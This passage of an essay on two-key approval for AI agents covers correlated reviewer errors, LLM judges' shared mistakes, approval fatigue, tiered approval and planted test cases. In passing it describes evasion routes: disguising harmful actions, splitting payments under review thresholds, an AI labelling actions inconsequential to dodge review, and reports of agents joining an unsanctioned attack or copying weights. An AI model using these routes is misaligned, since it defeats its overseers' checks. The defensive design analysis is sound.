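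Errors can be correlated even if the keyholders never communicate and have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 10% of harmful actions are so well disguised that any reviewer has a 50% chance of missing them, and that nobody misses the rest. Each check then misses 5% of harmful actions. Both checks miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation r between their errors is 0.47.

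The formula describes harmful actions that turn up at random. An agent trying to get something harmful approved will look for a good disguise, and if all its attempts are well disguised, a quarter will pass both checks.

### The cost in false refusals

A two-key rule stops a harmless action if either keyholder objects. If each wrongly refuses 4% of harmless actions, independently of the other, both approve 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of them, so the rule wrongly refuses 7.84%. The rule can also delay actions when a keyholder is unavailable.

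Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. A single check would wrongly refuse 400 harmless requests and let through an average of 0.5 harmful ones. Two independent checks would wrongly refuse 784 and let through an average of 0.025. The second check would therefore add 384 false refusals and stop 0.475 more harmful requests on average, which is about 800 false refusals for each additional harmful request stopped.

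Correlation does not change this ratio if it is equally strong for both kinds of mistake. With r at 0.3, the second check stops 30% fewer additional harmful actions and causes 30% fewer additional false refusals. So a company doesn't need to know r to judge whether a second check is worthwhile. If clearing up a false refusal takes a manager five minutes, 800 of them take about 67 hours. It would be worth spending that time to save an irreplaceable archive, but not to prevent a misfiled report.

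### When the keyholders ask different questions

An alignment keyholder and a control keyholder mostly look for different harms, although both should notice an agent trying to email the customer list to a stranger. The discussion so far has assumed that both look for the same harms.

In a hypothetical set of 100 harmful actions, 40 are detectable only by an alignment check, 40 only by a control check and 20 by both. Each check misses 5% of the actions it can detect. An alignment check alone lets through 43 actions: the 40 it cannot detect and 3 of the other 60. The next table compares this with two ways of adding another check.

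| Checks | Alignment-only harms let through | Control-only harms let through | Shared harms let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alignment check | 2 | 40 | 1 | 43 |
| Two independent alignment checks | 0.1 | 40 | 0.05 | 40.15 |
| One alignment check and one control check | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 4.05 |

A second alignment check almost eliminates the mistakes of the first, but it stops fewer than three additional harms because it has the same blind spot. A control check stops about 39. A second check can therefore add much more safety if it tests for something different from the first.

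The split is invented, but the conclusion does not depend on these exact numbers. If the control check missed half the harms visible to it, the mixed pair would let through 22.5 harmful actions, still far fewer than the 40.15 that two alignment checks would let through. If 5 harms were visible only to the alignment check, 5 only to the control check, and 90 to both, two alignment checks would let through about 5.2 and the mixed pair about 0.7. The advantage disappears only when every harm visible to the control check is also visible to the alignment check.

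Multiplying the error rates is valid only for the 20 harms that both keyholders can detect, and only if their errors are independent. Only one keyholder can detect each of the other 80, so the chance of missing it is that keyholder's full 5%. A company that multiplied the rates for all 100 would expect 0.25 harmful actions to get through, but the correct figure is about 4, or 16 times as many.

Correlation matters less for a mixed pair. If r were 0.3 for the 20 shared harms, the total would rise only from 4.05 to about 4.3, whereas halving each check's miss rate to 2.5% would reduce the total to about 2. A company with a mixed pair would do better to make each keyholder good at their own question than to worry about how often both miss the same thing. Neither effort helps with harms that no check can detect, so if there were ten of those as well, all ten would go through.

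### Separately written programs

Engineers faced the problem of correlated errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer compares the results. Some safety systems used this method in a form close to a two-key rule. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if two programs' outputs differed by too much, and the crew then had to rely on backup procedures.

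The method's supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

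Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures had been independent. In two of the cases, eight programs failed together. A score above 2.33 on a statistical test would have been enough to reject independence, and the score was 100.51.

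About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, or if the angle at an end point is zero, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Different backgrounds did not prevent such overlaps. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

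The data also show that redundancy was worth having. An average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. In an average pair, both programs failed on about 13, so adding a second program made failure roughly 50 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been nearly 2,000 times rarer.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result applied to every program. The programs they tested were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused them of inaccuracy. In one respect the experiment may have underestimated the problem, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in its specification, whereas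 two keyholders may both be working from a specification that is wrong.

Testing can rule out large correlations more easily than small ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The error rates in this section need fewer tests. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of harmful actions get past both checks, a company would need to try about 1,200 representative harmful actions and have at least one check catch each of them.

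### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the method again. Models can also act as extra reviewers at little cost. Whether either helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, the models matched 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On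 the larger one, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

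Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. This correction is necessary because accurate models often agree by both being right. On questions with two options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agreed 91% of the time, the measure would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Among the 130 models studied, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared each model only with those of other developers.

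Goel and colleagues also found that models give higher marks to models similar to themselves. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges still showed the preference after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The researchers warn that their results don't prove that similarity causes the bias and that multiple-choice questions may not represent ordinary use.

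Neither study gives values of r that fit into the formula above, but two studies from 2026 do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. For k judges with average correlation r, it is

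k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have led to fewer than one such question. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

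Some of these questions were ambiguous, so Kohli tested whether difficulty explained the models' shared mistakes, using disagreement among the 100 people to measure it. On the main set of questions, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% with finer categories of difficulty. People's mistakes overlapped less than the models' did, which favours having a person hold one of the keys, although people who can see a model's verdict tend to defer to it.

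*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small models with publicly available weights had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a set of safety questions, where they were right only 71% of the time, the correlation was 0.60.

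Leading models from different companies had about as many errors in common as models from one company. Changing the form of the question did not reliably reduce this overlap either. Pairing a leading model with a small one did reduce it, and the average correlation between their errors was only 0.07.

By the formula, pairing a leading model with a small one can let fewer harmful actions through than pairing two leading models, but it can also block more harmless ones. Suppose a leading model misses 8% of harmful actions and a small one misses 34%, roughly the error rates in the study's main comparison. Two leading models with r at 0.56 would both miss about 4.8% of harmful actions, while a leading model and a small one with r at 0.07 would both miss about 3.6%. If the models' error rates were the same on harmless actions, the mixed pair would wrongly refuse about 38% of them, compared with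 11% for the two leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in majority votes, where adding small models to a group of leading ones increased the independent information, but the three strongest models remained more accurate on their own.

These correlations come from tests of reading and judging answers, and the same models might share more or fewer mistakes when reviewing an agent's commands. The models in each test also answered the same question, so the results are better evidence about harms that both keyholders can see than about the benefit of checking intentions and limits separately.

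Using one model for both keys, with a separate prompt for each, would still be risky. If the model misreads a command or obeys an instruction hidden in it, both approvals can fail at once. Ordinary code can reduce this risk by doing much of the checking for the control key. For example, a program that compares the number of rows in a deletion with a fixed cap is less likely to fail in the same way as a language model because it doesn't share the model's training.

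Models can also imitate one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one unsanctioned attack, which suggests that copies of a model shouldn't be counted as separate approvers.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience with two-person approval. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately works out details such as the drug, the dose and the patient's identity. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example "this is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you confirm?".

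In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy specified independent checks, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*. The nurses independently checked only 36 of these doses (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5%, and left the check incomplete or skipped it for 6.5%.

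When the hospital required a double-check, doses that got one had 11% lower odds of an error than doses that didn't, but this difference could easily have been chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so double-checking may have had a useful benefit, no benefit or caused slight harm. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

The nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses that the hospital let them check alone. For these, the odds of an error were 29% lower than for doses that one nurse checked alone, and the errors were potentially less severe. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more careful answer than one who asks because of a rule. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so careful nurses may have asked for more of them.

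Earlier evidence on double-checking medicines is limited. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found only three quantitative studies, which showed a modest decrease in errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and considered three good. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. The review concluded that there was too little evidence that two checks were better than one.

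*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, agrees that good studies are lacking but argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. This is reasonable. Only three of the review's 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the review could show little about checks done properly.

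Two simulation studies help explain why second checks miss errors. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff had made 29 errors before the double-check, which caught none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still did not notice the error. Patient Safety Learning's *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help early-career nurses. It also mentions social loafing, in which people make less effort when they work in pairs.

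The hospital evidence suggests that a second signature does not guarantee a careful second check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that researchers often treat the record of a second check as proof that a real one took place. They also list reasons nurses skip or weaken the checks, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and junior staff's reluctance to question a senior colleague's work. Keyholders who review an agent's requests all day could face similar pressures.

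### How redundancy can reduce safety

A second check could even be worse than none. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more security forces might produce less security, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** Safeguards can fail from a single cause, and adding one can introduce a new cause. An extra guard, for example, might be working with the terrorists.
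- **Social shirking.** Each guard may take less care because others are on duty.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer may take bigger risks.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect follows from plausible assumptions, but not how large it is at a real power station. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested further ways extra guards could backfire and cited some interview evidence that these were happening at certain American plants. But he also pointed out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

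The formula shows roughly how strong these effects would have to be to cancel the benefit of a second keyholder. Suppose again that one attentive keyholder misses 5% of harmful actions and that r would be 0.3 for a pair. If having a partner makes each keyholder careless enough to miss about 13%, the pair lets through 5%, so it is no safer than one attentive person. The benefit also disappears if the keyholders stay attentive but the company, because it feels protected, allows its agents to propose three times as many harmful actions. Neither change seems far-fetched, given how much less careful people can become when they approve requests routinely.

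A two-key rule is less exposed to dishonest insiders than a guard force is. A guard often has weapons and access that could help an attacker, while an extra keyholder whose approval is required but never enough on its own can only block actions. Adding keyholders does increase the insider risk if it gives more people access to confidential data, or if any two of a larger group can approve an action.

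Common causes are harder to remove because they can be anything that both keyholders depend on. A misleading description of a command or a false backup report can deceive both, so they need separate sources of evidence. If both use language models, the company should measure how often the models miss the same harmful actions instead of assuming that different brands fail independently.

For example, suppose the company tries both checks on 400 harmful test actions that both should recognise. Each check misses 20, including 7 that both miss. The joint miss rate is 1.75%, seven times what it would be if the misses were independent, and r is about 0.32. With so few joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7% and 3.6%. The company would learn more from studying the 7 cases than from the rate, because it might find a common cause that it could remove.

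When the keyholders record their verdicts separately, as in the procedure for the retailer's deletion, neither can copy the other, but each may still check less carefully because they trust the other to be careful. To discourage this, the company can make each keyholder answerable for a particular question and occasionally insert a harmful request to see who catches it. The enforcement point would have to block these test requests even if both keyholders approved them. The company should score each keyholder separately on the tests, since a good record for the pair could hide a keyholder who approves everything.

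Managers who decide what an agent may do will be tempted to overcompensate for the second check by raising the agent's spending cap or giving it access to more data. The company can guard against this by setting the limits as if there were only one check and relaxing them only when tests show that two checks stop more harm than one. It can also reserve the second check for actions that would be hard or impossible to reverse, so that the keyholders have fewer requests to review and more time for each.

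## People as approvers of single actions

A company can have people hold both keys and approve each action before it takes effect. From December 2027, European law will require something similar for one kind of AI system.

### The EU rule on biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is probably the closest that legislation comes to a two-person rule for AI. It covers remote biometric identification, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* describes as identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a football club might use cameras at its gates to compare fans' faces with photographs of people it has banned. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the club may not act on a match, such as by turning a fan away, until at least two people with "the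 necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the rule on the grounds that two confirmations would be disproportionate. These are the areas where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies the requirements for this group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the AI Act, the club could therefore keep using an old system without a second steward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

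Both stewards judge whether the two faces belong to the same person, so a blurred photograph that misleads one may well mislead the other. Neither has to consider whether the club was right to ban the man, or how it would make amends for turning away the wrong one. Article 14(5) therefore adds a second opinion on one judgement but does not separate an alignment check from a control check. Article 14 also requires some things that a control keyholder would want, including the ability to override the system and a way to stop it safely, but it does not give anyone the separate job of approving them.

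The stewards also start from the software's answer, much as a nurse in a primed medication check starts from the expected dose. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Article 14 names this bias and requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of it.

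### Do two people resist automation bias better than one?

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured the bias. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick and pressing buttons in response to gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

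The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. With the aid, students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. A reviewer who sees an AI system's recommendation before deciding could likewise perform better overall but notice fewer of the problems the system misses.

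In a second experiment, also published as Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), 48 students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs. The student acting as pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers also varied the training and added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half the participants.

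The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of these events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Neither having a second person nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either number. Participants whose training covered the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling participants only that they must check every instruction did not significantly improve their performance, and no form of training reduced missed events.

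If one person misses 31% of unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), two people working independently should both miss about 10%, or 0.6 out of 6. With 48 pairs, an improvement that large would probably have shown up, but a smaller one might not have. The pairs also differed from two keyholders in that they shared a screen, the co-pilot had arithmetic to do, and only the pilot could respond. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a helper who shares the screen adds little, but weaker evidence about a second reviewer who works separately and can block the action.

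Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite studies in which overseers missed an AI system's errors or failed to intervene effectively, and others in which they introduced errors and biases of their own. In their view, the greatest danger is badly designed oversight that creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A steward who must confirm a match within five seconds from one poor photograph would be in that position.

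### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide some of the best data on what happens when people approve actions in large numbers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent still asked permission by default in March 2026 before every file change and command. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and later gave a figure of 97%. It calls the loss of attention from repeated approvals "approval fatigue". In August, the company made auto mode, in which a reviewing model decides instead of the user, the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

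A high acceptance rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's study with planted commands is better evidence, because every planted command was dangerous. The testers refused only 13.6% of them. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewing model's performance did not decline.

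The study also shows the effect that requiring approval from both the person and the model would have had. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the model blocked 937 and missed 116. People caught 6 of those 116, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The correlation between people's errors and the model's is only about 0.09. The person therefore added little because people missed nearly everything, not because they tended to miss the same commands as the model.

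Frequent requests can also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. A company that asks its staff to approve everything may end up with no human check, unless the enforcement point prevents staff from opting out.

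### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose that a retailer's agents make A requests a day, each review takes m minutes, and a reviewer can spend h hours a day on reviews. The number of reviewers needed for one key is

A × m/(60 × h)

With 10,000 requests a day, three minutes per review and six hours of reviewing per person per day, the retailer needs 84 reviewers (10,000 × 3/(60 × 6) = 83.3, rounded up). It needs 168 if the alignment key and the control key have separate reviewers. The table gives other cases, also assuming six hours of reviewing per person.

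| Requests reviewed per day | Minutes per review | Reviewers for one key | Reviewers for both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 84 | 168 |
| 500 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

These are minimum figures, since the retailer would need more people to cover nights, holidays and busy periods. If one person reviewed all 10,000 requests, they would have about two seconds for each.

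Hiring more reviewers does not stop each one's attention from declining during the day. At three minutes per review, someone who handles 120 requests a day reaches the fiftieth after two and a half hours, with 70 still to come. The attention of Anthropic's testers may have declined faster or more slowly than that of professional reviewers would, since the testers were approving coding commands in an artificial setting. But a company that plans for this workload should find out how careful its reviewers still are at the end of the day.

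### Asking only about consequential actions

The last row of the table is the most practical, and it depends on sending only 1% of requests to people. Tiered approval does this by sorting actions by how much harm they could cause. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do edits to files within the project, since the user can check and reverse them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewing model, which involves a person only after repeated refusals.

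Tiers are only as good as the rules that assign actions to them. If a user has given the agent standing permission to run any Python program, the agent could delete files, send data or do almost anything else without a review. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad permissions while it is running, although Anthropic accepts that its list of dangerous permissions will never be complete.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes a more detailed way to sort actions, using a risk score. The score would reflect what the action does, how sensitive the data is, whether untrusted text influenced the agent, how clearly someone delegated the authority, and whether the agent is behaving unusually. It would help identify which actions deserve a closer look among those that fixed rules permit, but it should not replace the rules. If a company forbids sending personal data outside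 without explicit approval, a low score must not cancel that requirement.

A threshold based on value also needs a limit on totals. If the retailer's staff review payments above €5,000, an agent could avoid review by paying a fraudulent €20,000 bill in five instalments of €4,000. The enforcement point would have to add up payments to the same recipient and send the second instalment for review, because it brings the total to €8,000.

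### Schulman's proposal

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed a different way of choosing what to ask people about. He was worried about a future in which AI systems outperform people at nearly every job, giving companies, and perhaps armies and governments, strong reasons to let AI run them. Under his proposal, the AI itself would have to stop and ask a person before taking a consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone.

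Before approving an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits. The AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman pointed out that developers could start now, since it is already useful for an assistant to ask before spending its user's money or giving a password to another website.

The proposal addresses the right weakness, because most of Anthropic's testers approved commands they would probably have refused if they had thought about them. It also allows for cases that no rule anticipates. A list of consequential actions might omit cancelling a stranger's gym reservation, but a well-trained agent could recognise that this would harm somebody and ask first.

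However, a self-imposed leash is a weak safeguard against a misaligned system. The AI decides when to ask for approval, so an AI that wants to avoid scrutiny can classify all its actions as inconsequential. An AI with good intentions can also misjudge which actions are consequential. The leash is therefore best used in addition to the enforcement point, which should require approval for every action on its own list and for any other action the AI raises.

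The quiz has a similar problem if the AI writes it. The gym agent could teach its user about the booking system, test him on it and never mention the customer it was about to remove. He would pass the quiz without learning the main reason to refuse. To avoid this, someone else or a separate reviewing model should write the questions. The questions should always cover who could lose from the action and whether anyone can undo it.

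Reviewers also need time to understand each decision. At half an hour each, 100 consequential decisions a day would require nine reviewers for one key, compared with three at ten minutes each. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to abandon the requirement because it would slow things down. He thought an even more serious flaw was that regulators might extend it too far. New York's subway still has conductors, he said, because their union lobbied for them, and other professions could demand similar protection from AI. That could lead to a long list of compulsory approvals that preserve jobs without preventing harm, and so many requests would make reviewers less attentive to the important ones.

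### Requests that show what authority the agent is using

Another remedy is to improve the request. *Authorization Architectures* argues that a bare "Allow this action?" reproduces the original problem, because it does not show the reviewer what they would be authorising. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. A request to "set up billing access" would look fine to most reviewers, but the mismatch would be hard to miss if the screen put "read-only access to billing" beside "full control of the account". Showing which text influenced the agent can also help a reviewer spot a confused deputy.

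But reviewers may not use the right information even when it is displayed. Participants in the crew experiment followed more than half of the aid's wrong instructions, although accurate gauges were on the screen each time. Adding the word "Verify" did not help. A better design might require the reviewer to use the evidence. For example, the retailer's reviewers could enter how many orders they expect a deletion to remove before the screen shows the actual number. If they expect 2 million and the number is 5 million, they have a reason to stop.

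Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for individual actions but 39% of its plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often differ from what they want. However, a plan does not show what each command will do, so approving a plan cannot replace the check on an irreversible command.

### Sampling and planted cases

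A company can also let low-risk actions go ahead and have people review a random sample. If the retailer samples 5% of 10,000 actions a day, its staff review 500, which takes five people at three minutes per action. The agent must not be able to predict which actions they will review.

Sampling is of little use against a single disastrous action, which has a 95% chance of escaping review. It works much better against repeated harm. If an agent takes the same harmful action 50 times, the chance that at least one instance is in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Discovery also depends on how attentive the reviewers are. If they recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. If they recognise only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, it falls to 29%.

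Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. Sampling belongs mostly to systemic oversight. Sampling would help the retailer discover that its agent regularly sends customers' addresses to the wrong supplier, but it would not restore a deleted archive.

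Planted cases show how attentive reviewers are. Anthropic's method is simple and safe because it changes only the text of the request, so nothing dangerous runs if the tester approves it. The retailer could do the same with a few requests each week and compare how many its reviewers catch at different times of day and after different numbers of reviews. If they caught far fewer after the fortieth request, the retailer could shorten their shifts.

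Measuring how well an individual reviewer performs takes time. If someone catches 16 out of 20 planted cases, their true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. After a year of 20 cases a month, a rate of 80% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The results will also be too optimistic if the planted cases are easier than real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the typical test, such as a command to delete everything, and still overlook a payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed. The people who write the cases should therefore keep varying them and base some on real incidents.

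Knowing that some requests are tests may also keep reviewers alert, but there is less evidence for this. The training that worked in the crew experiment described the errors people make and how to avoid them, and participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The safest use of planted cases is to measure how much protection an approval step gives and to change the step if it gives too little.

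### Judging approval by its effect on outcomes

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, the retailer would have to show that having two qualified people approve every deletion made losses fewer or less serious, not just that the approvals took place.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

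The comparison is useful but not conclusive because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions themselves may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful percentage will fall even if auto mode is no safer. A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning similar tasks to different approval methods in a test environment where it can undo any damage.

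In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes comparing decision rules by simulating many possible futures. His method rejects any rule that breaks a set limit too often, or whose average loss in the worst cases is too high, and then compares the expected benefits of the rest. Suppose one approval rule costs the retailer €1,000 every week, while another costs nothing in most weeks but €100,000 in one week out of a hundred. Their average cost is the same, but in the worst 1% of weeks the second rule costs 100 times as much. A retailer that could not survive a €100,000 loss should choose the first.

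A simulation of human approval is only as realistic as its assumptions about people. If the retailer assumes that reviewers catch 95% of harmful requests, human approval will look excellent, but if it assumes 13.6%, human approval may look hardly worth having. The retailer should use the catch rate from its own planted cases. It should also measure drawbacks such as false refusals, delays and the burden on reviewers, which *Authorization Architectures* says evaluations should include.

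Outcomes are hardest to measure for the rarest and worst events. A company that has never lost an archive cannot tell from its records whether its reviewers are the reason. Approval may also have some value beyond the harm it prevents, since *Authorization Architectures* calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a person and open to challenge afterwards. Still, if reviewers keep missing planted cases, the company should give them fewer requests and more time. Until their results improve, it should not treat their approval as a reason to relax any other safeguard.

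## Approving objectives, training and release

Checking an agent's actions one at a time does little good if its objective is wrong. The retailer might, for example, tell its agent to minimize the cost of storing orders, forgetting that the fraud team needs the old ones. A keyholder who checks each deletion against this instruction will approve it, because deleting orders lowers that cost. Even a keyholder who notices the problem has to catch it every time. If the agent proposes 200 harmful deletions a month and the keyholder catches 95% of them, ten a month get through until somebody corrects the instruction.

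A powerful model may also do harm before anyone deploys it, in which case an approval at release would come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a model could manipulate its overseers during training, or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to computers outside the company's control.

A two-key rule can therefore apply to four earlier decisions:

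| Decision | Question for the alignment keyholder | Question for the control keyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a written specification | Does it describe what the principals want and what they forbid? | Does it set limits that somebody can enforce? |
| Starting or continuing a training run | Does the training reward the intended behaviour? | Could the model get out of its training environment, and can staff stop the run? |
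| Granting wider permissions | Do the principals want the system to do this work? | What is the worst it could do with the new permissions, and can people withdraw them? |
| Releasing a model | Does the finished model pursue what its developer and users legitimately want? | Will the safeguards hold if it doesn't, and can the developer take it back? |

The last question is hardest to answer when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

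### The Last Judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains an early idea for a veto over an AI's objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky was planning a superintelligent AI and did not want its programmers to give it a list of moral principles, because they would get some wrong. Instead, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would reason this way about everyone and look for wishes on which people strongly agreed.

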